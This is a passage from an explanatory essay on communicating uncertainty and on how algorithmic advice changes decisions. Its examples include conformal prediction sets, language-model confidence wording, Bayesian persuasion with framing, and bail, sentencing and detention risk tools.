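Sentences can cause the same confusion as graphs. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* warns that readers who are told a drug has a 97% probability of beating a placebo on average may think it has a 97% chance of helping a particular patient. In the boulder game, the data make it practically certain that the better boulder goes farther on average, but it still loses 43% of contests. The paper suggests stressing the words "on average".

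### When the width of an interval matters

A model's estimate of one person's risk is uncertain. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends showing this uncertainty to doctors. In its simulated examples of models built on small samples, the plausible values for one patient's risk often spanned the whole range from 0 to 1.

A reader who must decide at once and knows nothing else can ignore an interval's width. If the estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying averages 70%, lender B, who needs a chance of at least two thirds, should lend whether the plausible range is wide or narrow. The width matters once the lender has information of its own. Suppose the 70% comes from 10 similar applicants, 7 of whom repaid, and the loan officer knows of 5 more, only 1 of whom repaid. Pooling them gives 8 out of 15, or 53%, so B should refuse. If the 70% comes from 100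 applicants instead, pooling gives 71 out of 105, or 68%, and B should lend. An officer who sees only "70%" can't tell these cases apart. The width also matters to someone who could postpone the decision and collect more data.

### Dots and significance labels

A chart can show a whole distribution as a fixed number of dots, so that readers can find a probability by counting. If a chart of possible bus arrival times has 50 dots and 5 of them lie before 8:10, the chance that the bus comes before 8:10 is 10%. Fernandes and colleagues tested such charts in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Decisions made with 50 dots earned about 97% of the best possible payoff, around 5 percentage points more than those made without any display of uncertainty. The gain is small partly because people could do well in this task without a display, as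 Wu and colleagues' reanalysis showed.

Marking the average on a chart can undo some of the benefit of showing the spread, because people may judge an effect by the distance between two averages and neglect the spread around them. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues on buying a player for a fantasy sports team. It tested eight designs, including intervals and dots, with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark caused a small bias. The designs that gave the most accurate estimates did not lead to the best decisions, so a designer needs to test a chart on the decision it is meant for.

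A significance label discards much more information than a chart does, and researchers often reduce a result to the label even when they have the numbers. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (2016), McShane and Gal described a study in which one group of terminal cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and another lived 7.5. They asked researchers which group of patients in the study had lived longer on average. The p-value has no bearing on that question, but when it was given as 0.27 instead of 0.01, many researchers no longer said that the first group had lived longer. McShane and Gal found that this all-or-nothing reading was weaker, but still present, when researchers had to choose a treatment instead of judging the evidence, and weaker still when the choice had personal consequences. Studies that ask only for interpretations may therefore exaggerate how much the label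 distorts choices.

*Not a panacea* found that adding descriptive statistics and effect sizes to abstracts did not fully correct medical students' misconceptions about p-values. The evidence has a flaw, however, because in one of the invented abstracts, patients on a supposedly beneficial drug had higher cholesterol than patients on the placebo, which may have confused some students.

### Officials reading evidence

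In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, such as the staff of international organizations. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected public programmes to work better than the other groups did and were more certain of it, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. When participants read evaluation results, they reacted more to good news than to bad and paid little attention to confidence intervals.

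Vivalt's *Variance neglect* is named for this inattention to intervals. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study then finds a rise of 8. If the study's standard error is 1.5, Bayes' rule moves the official's estimate 80% of the way to the study's, to 6.8. If the standard error is 6, the estimate moves only 20% of the way, to 3.2. An official who ignores the interval and always moves halfway ends at 5 in both cases. If the programme is worth funding only above 4 points, this official will fund it after either study, although the imprecise one doesn't justify doing so.

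Reacting more to good news than to bad has a different effect, making the official's estimate drift upwards on average. Suppose a study is equally likely to come out 5 points above or 5 points below what the official expects, and the official moves 60% of the way towards a good result but only 40% towards a bad one. The estimate then rises by 3 points or falls by 2, an average gain of half a point per study. This drift couldn't happen if the official followed Bayes' rule. An agency that wants funding could exploit it by supplying many honest studies.

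Officials can also understand an impact correctly but give it too little weight when they value a programme. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that when a programme's impact rose by 1%, valuations rose by 0.33% among officials and 0.21% among the general public. The officials were 192 federal employees in 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. If these elasticities held over the whole range, doubling a programme's impact would raise officials' valuations by 26% and the public's by 16%.

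If officials valued programmes in proportion to their impact, the elasticity would be 1. They might have good reasons to go lower, for instance if they doubt that a large programme would deliver its promised effect. But Toma and Bell present evidence that the low elasticity is partly due to the difficulty of weighing several numbers at once, and two simple aids helped. One showed two programmes side by side. The other, according to Toma and Bell's trial registration, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity* (2021), converted a programme's total cost into an annual cost per person affected. For example, a programme that costs $6 million over three years and reaches 4,000 people costs $500 per person per year.

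In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the aids raised the elasticity by 0.20 among officials, which would make a doubling of impact worth 44% more instead of 26%. Among the public, the side-by-side view added 0.25 and the calculation 0.17. The calculation's effect is more telling because it uses only the total cost, the duration and the number of people, so it gives the reader no new information and a perfect reasoner would have ignored it. However, the calculation leaves out how much each person gains, so it can make a programme that helps many people slightly look better than one that helps fewer people a great deal.

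### How a prediction set is built

Many predictions concern categories, such as diagnoses, for which an interval makes no sense. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others introduced in 1999, gives a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and gives a probability to each of four findings: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and other lung opacity. A hospital wants sets that contain the true finding 90% of the time. It takes 19 past patients with known diagnoses who weren't in the model's training data, and records the probability that the model gave to each patient's true finding. From lowest to highest, these might be 0.04, 0.12, 0.19, 0.23 and so on. The hospital uses the second lowest, 0.12, as its cut-off, so each new patient's set contains every finding with a probability of at least 0.12. If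 the model gives 0.70 to normal, 0.20 to COVID-19 and 0.05 to each of the others, the set is "normal or COVID-19". If it gives 0.94 to normal and 0.02 to each of the others, the set is "normal".

This works if the new patient and the 19 old ones come from the same population in no particular order. The probability assigned to the new patient's true finding is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set misses the true finding only if that probability is one of the two lowest, which has a chance of 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the kth lowest of the past probabilities, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

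The argument doesn't require the model to be calibrated or even good, because a poor model just leads to longer sets. But the 90% is an average over all patients. It can still hold if eight ninths of patients are easy cases whose sets are right 95% of the time, and the sets for the remaining ninth are right only half the time. A doctor who reads one set as "90% certain" may therefore be far too confident about a hard case.

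### Sets for people who guard against bad outcomes

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so a reader who wants the best average payoff would do better with calibrated probabilities. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show that sets are the right report for a reader who instead wants a payoff they can count on with a probability of, say, 90%, and wants this guaranteed payoff to be as high as possible on average over all cases.

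Kiyani and colleagues prove that a reader who knows only the set and its coverage should take the action whose worst payoff over the findings in the set is highest. The table applies this rule to the patient whose set is "normal or COVID-19", using payoffs from their X-ray experiment. The last column averages over all four findings.

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | Worst case in the set | Average payoff |
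|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.05 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.70 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.25 |

The cautious doctor orders more tests, and the doctor who maximizes the average does nothing.

Their main theorem is that if the designer chooses the sets well, no policy based on the full list of probabilities gives the cautious reader a higher guaranteed payoff, on average, than the sets do. To build the best sets, the designer puts the permitted misses where leaving out a finding raises the guaranteed payoff most, rather than using one cut-off for everyone.

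The designer has to know the reader's payoffs to build these sets, so a set designed for one doctor may suit another badly. Calibrated probabilities, by contrast, serve every reader who maximizes their average payoff. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one report could serve many cautious readers.

This kind of caution also does not account for how bad the missed outcomes are. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of being normal and a 5% chance of COVID-19. Doing nothing has a payoff of 10 if the patient is normal and −1,000, instead of 0, if the patient has COVID-19. A doctor who maximizes the average payoff would test this patient, but one who wants the highest payoff that is 90% certain would do nothing, because the payoff of 10 has a probability of 95%. Someone who fears rare disasters needs a much smaller error rate or a different criterion.

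In the X-ray experiment, a policy of maximizing the average payoff took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With an error rate of 2%, the method of Kiyani and colleagues reduced this share to below 10%, while average payoffs fell by less than 5%. Much of the contrast comes from the payoffs, which the researchers constructed with the help of AI. Under these payoffs, taking no action is better on average than ordering more tests for a patient who has either COVID-19 or no disease, unless the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. A larger penalty for missing the disease would have made the average-maximizing policy more careful too. In a second test, on film recommendations, the method cut the share of disliked films among its recommendations by 75%, while the average payoff fell by 15%.

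### When people choose from sets

No people took part in those tests, so they show what sets can do for a reader who follows the worst-case rule. Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues found that people classified cases more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. Conformal sets vary in length from case to case, so people can see which cases are hard. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that, for easy images, people did no better with sets than with the model's top guess or top few guesses, and sometimes did worse. Sets had some advantage for images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were short.

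Some systems go further and require the person to choose from the set. Suppose a radiologist working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and the sets contain the true finding for 90, independently of the radiologist's errors. The radiologist will now misdiagnose all 10 patients whose sets miss the true finding, including about 8 they would have diagnosed correctly alone. They would have made 18 errors on the other 90 patients, and the shorter list may prevent some of these. The requirement raises accuracy only if it prevents more than 8. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found in a large experiment that people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could overrule it. In later work with Thejaswi, they treat errors that people would not have made without such a system as a harm to be limited, even when overall accuracy rises.

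### What readers infer from a model's wording

Language models usually report in sentences, and readers have to infer from the wording how far to trust an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these inferences with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Each of the 301 participants read a model's explanations for 40 answers and, without seeing the model's probabilities, estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

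The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. On multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how accurate the answers were.

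In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. More certain wording strongly raised people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its uncertainty, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

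However, people's own answers didn't become more accurate. Participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better option, and these participants knew little about the subjects. Suppose instead that a correct answer is worth $1 to a user, who can look up the correct answer to any question for $0.20. Half of the model's answers are right 90% of the time and the other half 40%. Without words of confidence, the user does best by looking up everything and earns $0.80 per question. With accurate words, the user accepts the confident answers, looks up the others and earns $0.85.

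Better wording can't give readers more information than the model's own confidence provides. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests on realistic factual questions and finds that models' scores for separating right answers from wrong ones cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, on the scale Steyvers and colleagues used. At this level, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 questions, it would decline to answer more than 60. Hedging avoids some of this loss because the reader still gets the answer and can decide whether to check it.

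Readers don't always notice hedges. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, a randomized trial from 2020, compared summaries that described a drug's effect as "shown" with others that mentioned only an "indication" of an effect. The wording made no clear difference to how beneficial readers thought the drug was. Naming three sources of uncertainty instead of two lowered the share who considered the drug possibly beneficial from 56% to 47%, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline. Perhaps specialists use "indication" to grade evidence, but other readers pass over the word and need a plainer phrase that everybody understands, such as "I am not sure".

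### Framing

Wording can also affect readers when it has no connection to the facts of the case. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this effect to Bayesian persuasion. In its model, the reporter first chooses a frame, such as a slogan or a tone, without looking at the state. The frame determines the decision-maker's prior belief. The reporter then sends a report according to a rule it has committed to, and the decision-maker updates that prior by Bayes' rule. In this model, "I am sure" is part of the frame if a chatbot attaches it to every answer, but it gives the reader information if the chatbot attaches it only to answers with a high probability.

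A tiny change of frame can have a large effect if the reporting rule is fixed. Suppose a prosecutor like Kamenica and Gentzkow's implicates every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. If the judge believes that 33% of defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt after an implicating report is 49.6%, just under the 50% that the judge requires, and the judge convicts nobody. If a frame raises the judge's prior to one third, the probability reaches exactly 50%, and the judge convicts everyone implicated, about two thirds of all defendants. (The paper's text reverses the rule for guilty and innocent defendants, but its figures fit this version.)

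A prosecutor who can also change the reporting rule does not need such precision. With a prior of 33%, the prosecutor can implicate 49% of the innocent instead of 50% and still secure almost as many convictions. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that a reporter who can choose both the frame and the rule loses little from small errors in predicting a frame's effect. When the rule is fixed, finding even a nearly optimal frame is computationally intractable in general.

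Framing can leave a decision-maker worse off than no report would, which ordinary persuasion can't. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, but a frame makes the judge start from 40%. The prosecutor can then implicate two thirds of the innocent, and the judge will still convict everyone implicated. The conviction rate rises to 77%, from 60% when the judge starts from the correct prior, and only 39% of those convicted are guilty. The judge decides 53% of cases correctly, compared with 70% if they acquitted everyone. The rule that posteriors must average to the prior doesn't protect the judge here, because the prior is wrong.

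Some framing effects don't fit this model. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose differently between two programmes against a disease depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. Both descriptions implied the same probabilities, so the wording seems to have changed how people valued the outcomes rather than what they believed. Dütting and colleagues rely on other evidence, including an experiment in which players behaved differently when the same game was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changed what they expected of each other.

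To apply the model, a reporter has to predict what people will believe after reading a frame, and Dütting and colleagues use language models for this. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 a real outdoor brand's slogan and product description and asked how stylish and durable a fashion-conscious buyer would think the clothes were. They also asked 55 people to judge, from the same buyer's point of view, which of two descriptions was more likely to fit the products, and combined the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities, and Claude's ranked the four product types in the same order. The researchers then had the models rewrite the text repeatedly to raise the brand's predicted payoff, which rose. But the 55 people had judged only the original text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rewritten versions would change real buyers' beliefs as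 predicted.

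## How a recommendation changes the decision-maker's incentives

A recommendation names an action, so whoever turns a prediction into a recommendation must decide how much risk is acceptable. A forecaster who says only "take an umbrella" has decided what chance of rain makes an umbrella worth carrying. Courts in Kentucky used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions to score arrested people from 0 to 24 for the risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in only 32% of cases.

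Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what the judges were already doing, and that a cut-off of 2 would have suggested that the state wanted them to be stricter. A legislature that moves the cut-off states its preference openly and leaves the risk scores unchanged, unlike a developer who skews the scores.

Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the decisions. But in Kentucky, judges already had the predictions before they received the recommendations.

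### Bail in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention whether the risk level was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not give the score. Under the new law, the state recommended "no money bail" for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

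A judge who has heard that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation that applies to every moderate-risk defendant. If a recommendation affects decisions only by informing the judge, this one should have had no effect.

Albright's alternative theory is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame for a mistake. In the model, a judge requires money bail when

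p × c_m > q × c_d.

The judge requires money when p × c_m is greater than q × c_d. Here p is the probability of misconduct if the judge requires no money, and c_m is the damage to the judge's reputation if misconduct follows. The probability that a defendant who must pay stays in jail is q, and c_d is the harm to the judge from jailing the defendant. Suppose that q × c_d is 1 and c_m is 4. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 25%. If the state has recommended leniency, the judge can point to the recommendation when misconduct follows, which might lower c_m to 2.5. The threshold then rises to 40%, although the judge's estimate of each defendant's risk has not changed. This theory predicts more leniency for low and moderate risks and no change for high risks.

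Albright tested the two theories on the first bail decisions in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, during which the scoring method stayed the same. The same law also required police to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

One research design compares the change in the share of lenient decisions among low and moderate risks with the change among high risks, who got no recommendation. Relative to high risks, the share for low and moderate risks rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or about 50%. It rose at every score from 0 to 13, including by 15 percentage points from a base of 60% at a score of 0 and by 10 points from a base of 18% at a score of 13.

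The other design uses only cases close to the cut-off score of 14. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the cut-off and "high" for those above it, and because those just above it more often had a felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the rate of lenient bail at a score of 14 (16%).

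Both estimates may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may therefore have been hearing the prediction for the first time. To find out how many, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail at that line was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges were already using risk levels in 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases. The effect of the recommendation itself, in percentage points, is then

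R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L,

where L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Since the gap of 6.5 before the law included 80% of L, L can't have been more than 8.1. R therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2, which means that the recommendation increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%.

This range doesn't account for sampling error, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The range also depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had been using risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a range that includes zero.

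The most convincing evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges is a check in Albright that doesn't depend on the 80% figure. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour and a score of 0. A judge could see that these defendants were low risks without hearing the label, yet lenient decisions for them rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

### Is it really about blame?

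The Kentucky data show that recommendations can change decisions without new predictions, but they don't show why. The evidence that blame is the reason is anecdotal. Albright cites judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a low bail that was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let a patient go after software had rated them high risk.

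Other explanations also fit. Judges may have wanted to do as the legislature asked, or to avoid having to give a reason. The recommendation may even have changed their beliefs. The risk levels came without probabilities, so a judge could have taken the recommendation as a sign that a "moderate" risk was safer than it sounded, though this explanation is less likely for defendants with no record. In the paper, Albright attributes the effect to liability and, in a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, more loosely to "preferences". It would be worth testing whether the effect is larger for judges who will soon face an election, as it should be if blame is the reason.

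The study also measures only what judges decided. It can't tell us whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

### A model of costly disagreement

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens when a mistake costs the decision-maker more if it went against advice. Let c₁ be the loss from refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid, and c₂ the loss from lending to somebody who defaults. Suppose that a default costs the loan officer an extra Δ if the software had recommended "refuse". After that recommendation, the officer lends only when the probability of default is at most

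c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

For lender B, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2, so the limit is one third without the extra cost. If Δ is 2, the limit falls to one fifth, and the officer needs an 80% chance of repayment instead of 67%. Going against "approve" could also carry an extra cost, but probably a smaller one, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The extra penalty may come from an institution, for example if an employer audits bad outcomes or a patient sues a doctor who departed from accepted practice, but it may also be psychological. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the reference point is what the officer would have got by following the advice, and losses count twice as much as gains, then Δ for lender B is 2.

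Such an officer can do worse with advice than without it. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, the officer's impression from an interview is right 80% of the time, and the software's recommendation is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent. Without the software, the officer lends after every good interview and the bank gains 0.20 per applicant. If the interview is good but the software recommends "refuse", the applicant still has a 73% chance of repaying, so the officer should lend. An officer who needs an 80% chance of repayment refuses, and the bank's gain falls to 0.16. This officer interprets the evidence correctly, unlike the radiologists who double-counted it, so training in statistics wouldn't help.

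When people follow one recommendation too readily, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving it less often. They also suggest letting the software answer "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. If nobody gets extra blame after "don't know", a designer can always find a rule under which the person and the software together do at least as well as either would alone.

The same problem can arise when the software shows only a probability, because people may read a high one as advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the prediction in close cases. In one of their examples, the probability of misconduct is the average of two independent numbers, one from a judge's impression of the defendant and one from a model's data. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Jailing somebody who would have behaved counts as a loss of 1, and so does releasing somebody who then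 offends, so the judge should jail anyone whose probability of misconduct is above 50%.

The model's predictions range from 25% to 75%. Suppose the judge suffers an extra loss of 2 after releasing a defendant with a prediction above 50% who then commits misconduct. The judge will now release such a defendant only if the probability of misconduct is 25% or less. It never is, so the judge jails them all, whatever impression they made.

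| What the judge sees | Extra blame? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | No | 0.375 |
| Every prediction | No | 0.333 |
| Every prediction | Yes | 0.354 |
| Only predictions below 40% or above 60% | Yes | 0.340 |

Blame removes half of the benefit of the predictions, and withholding predictions between 40% and 60% recovers about two thirds of that loss. The judge makes slightly worse decisions about defendants just below 50%, for whom the prediction was useful and carried no extra blame. But the judge can again use their own impression of defendants just above 50%.

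This remedy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the judge and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, apart from the extra blame. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if they disagree, the designer may benefit from a judge who follows advice too readily. Kentucky's legislature wanted more leniency than its judges did, so it had no reason to reduce its influence over them. The second assumption is that judges face no extra blame when they receive no recommendation. In Albright's model, a recommendation protects the judge from blame, so withholding it would remove that protection.

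### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores for many nonviolent felony defendants. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If a defendant's score was low enough, a ticked box on the front of the file recommended an alternative punishment; otherwise, the file gave no recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation may have reduced paperwork as well as blame, because judges who departed from the state's sentencing guidelines had to justify it in writing, and the ticked box brought the milder sentence within the guidelines.

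Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases, and the overall rate of imprisonment for eligible defendants did not change. Judges offset any leniency the ticked box produced by giving harsher sentences to people whose box was empty. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software give no recommendation in close cases, but in Virginia an empty box meant a higher score, so judges could treat it as advice to be strict. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that withholding a recommendation may not be neutral when it signals an especially high or low risk.

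Virginia had introduced a different score for sex offenders a year earlier, which could only lengthen the recommended sentences. If a defendant's score passed a cut-off, the upper limit of the recommended range rose by 50% or more. Defendants just above the lowest cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be imprisoned than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet after the state introduced the score, the overall imprisonment rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter.

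Stevenson and Doleac think that low scores gave judges political cover. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. Several judges told them that releasing somebody who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up somebody who wouldn't have. The judge can later cite a low score as a second opinion. The score only ranked defendants and gave no probability of reoffending, which counts against the alternative explanation that judges learned sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The evidence that blame matters is still indirect, but it is somewhat stronger here than in Kentucky because some of it comes from the judges themselves.

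The nonviolent score did not clearly reduce reoffending either. One reason is that judges had aims that the score did not reflect. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often spared young defendants with high scores. The score raised the imprisonment rate of defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac likewise find no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

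### Immigration detention

Officers who answer to a supervisor may find it harder to disagree with software than judges do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation and cut referrals by two thirds. After that, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

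The tool's release recommendations mattered even though officers had rejected well over half of them, because officers almost never released anybody whom the tool recommended detaining. They became only slightly more willing to do so after the tool stopped recommending release, and when they did, supervisors overruled them more often than before. The disincentive to disagree is easier to see here than in Kentucky, because an officer who went against the tool risked having a supervisor reverse the decision.

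The pattern seems to have lasted. According to HSToday, an inspector general found that ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The inspectors sampled 266 of those releases and found insufficient justification for 190, which makes it less likely that paperwork deterred officers from releasing more people.

At the same time, ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk, so Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. The Kentucky study is therefore better evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own. ICE's change still shows how much an agency can achieve by altering its software. ICE had in effect decided to detain more people, and Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes openly, as they would without software.

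## Choosing recommendations by how people respond to them

People may follow a recommendation to avoid blame, to save paperwork or because they believe it, and the software's designer often can't tell which. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) set these reasons aside. They ask what a person would decide after each message the software could give, and look for the recommendation rule that leads to the best decisions.

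### The decision after each message

The main example is a company that gives its hiring managers software that, for each applicant, recommends "hire", recommends "don't hire" or gives no recommendation. The software uses data the managers don't see, such as assessment results, and the managers know things that aren't in the data, such as how the interview went. For each of the three possible messages, the manager has a potential decision, which is what they would do if they received it. The company observes only one of these three decisions, because the manager receives only one message per applicant.

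Three yes-or-no decisions can combine in eight ways, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four response types.

| Response type | After "don't hire" | After no recommendation | After "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Hire or refuse | The same | The same |
| Comply | Refuse | Hire or refuse | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Hire or refuse | Refuse |
| Change | Hire or refuse | The opposite | As after "don't hire" |

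The classification adapts one that Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin published in 1996 for studies in which people don't always take the treatment they're assigned.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move a manager towards the recommended action. This assumption, called monotonicity, rules out defying and changing. The manager's behaviour then depends only on their active decision, which is what they do without a recommendation, and on whether they comply. Monotonicity can fail if the rule for making recommendations is unusual. If the software made recommendations only about weak applicants, even "hire" would indicate a weak applicant, and a manager might sensibly reject everyone with a recommendation and hire the rest.

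### Whose decision does the advice change?

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their approach on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They saw the role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Role and type together determined whether an applicant was good or bad.

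| Personality type | 2 engineers | 2 salespeople | 1 communications applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad |
| B | Good | Good | Bad |
| C | Good | Good | Bad |
| D | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Bad | Good |

Participants could look up this information at any time, along with an explanation of their algorithm. They never learned whether a decision was correct, but they earned a $2 bonus if their decision about one randomly chosen applicant was correct. Somebody who knows only the role does best by hiring the engineers and salespeople, which gives the correct decision for 19 of the 25 applicants, or 76%. An algorithm that uses only the personality type does best by rejecting type A and hiring everyone else, which gives the same accuracy.

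For type E applicants, the best recommendation differs from the best decision. Three of the five applicants are good, so an algorithm that decides alone should hire all five. But participants know that every engineer is good, and can be expected to hire the two engineers whatever the algorithm recommends. The recommendation therefore matters only for the other three applicants, two of whom are bad. This makes "don't hire" the better recommendation, even though it is wrong for three of the five applicants.

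The general formula for the average result of a rule is

E[Y(A)] + E[τ × 1(R = "hire", A = 0, C = 1)] − E[τ × 1(R = "don't hire", A = 1, C = 1)].

Here R is the recommendation, and τ is the gain from hiring an applicant instead of refusing them. A is the active decision, which is 1 if the manager would hire the applicant without a recommendation and 0 if not. C is 1 if the manager complies with the recommendation. E[Y(A)] is the average result of the active decisions, and 1(…) is 1 for applicants who meet the conditions in the brackets and 0 for everyone else. The second term adds the gains from applicants the manager hires only because of the recommendation, and the third subtracts the gains from those the manager refuses only because of it. Other applicants don't count in these two terms, because the recommendation doesn't change whether they are hired.

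If a good hire is worth 1 and a bad one −1, hiring a type E applicant gains 0.2 on average, but hiring one of the three who aren't engineers loses 0.33 on average. An algorithm trained to predict who is good will estimate the average for all type E applicants, but the company needs the average for those who aren't engineers. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, likewise choose recommendations on the assumption that people will only partly follow them.

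The formula assumes that a recommendation affects the result only through the decision. It would not account for a manager who, on the software's advice, hires an applicant they doubt and then puts little effort into training that person.

### Four algorithms

McLaughlin and Spiess gave most participants recommendations from one of four algorithms, each of which would be best if people behaved in a particular way. About 120 people received no recommendations.

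| Algorithm | "Don't hire" | No recommendation | "Hire" | Best if people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A | – | B, C, D, E | Follow all advice |
| Complementary | A, E | – | B, C, D | Follow advice except about engineers, whom they always hire |
| Triage | A | B, C | D, E | Follow all advice, and use the role well when they get none |
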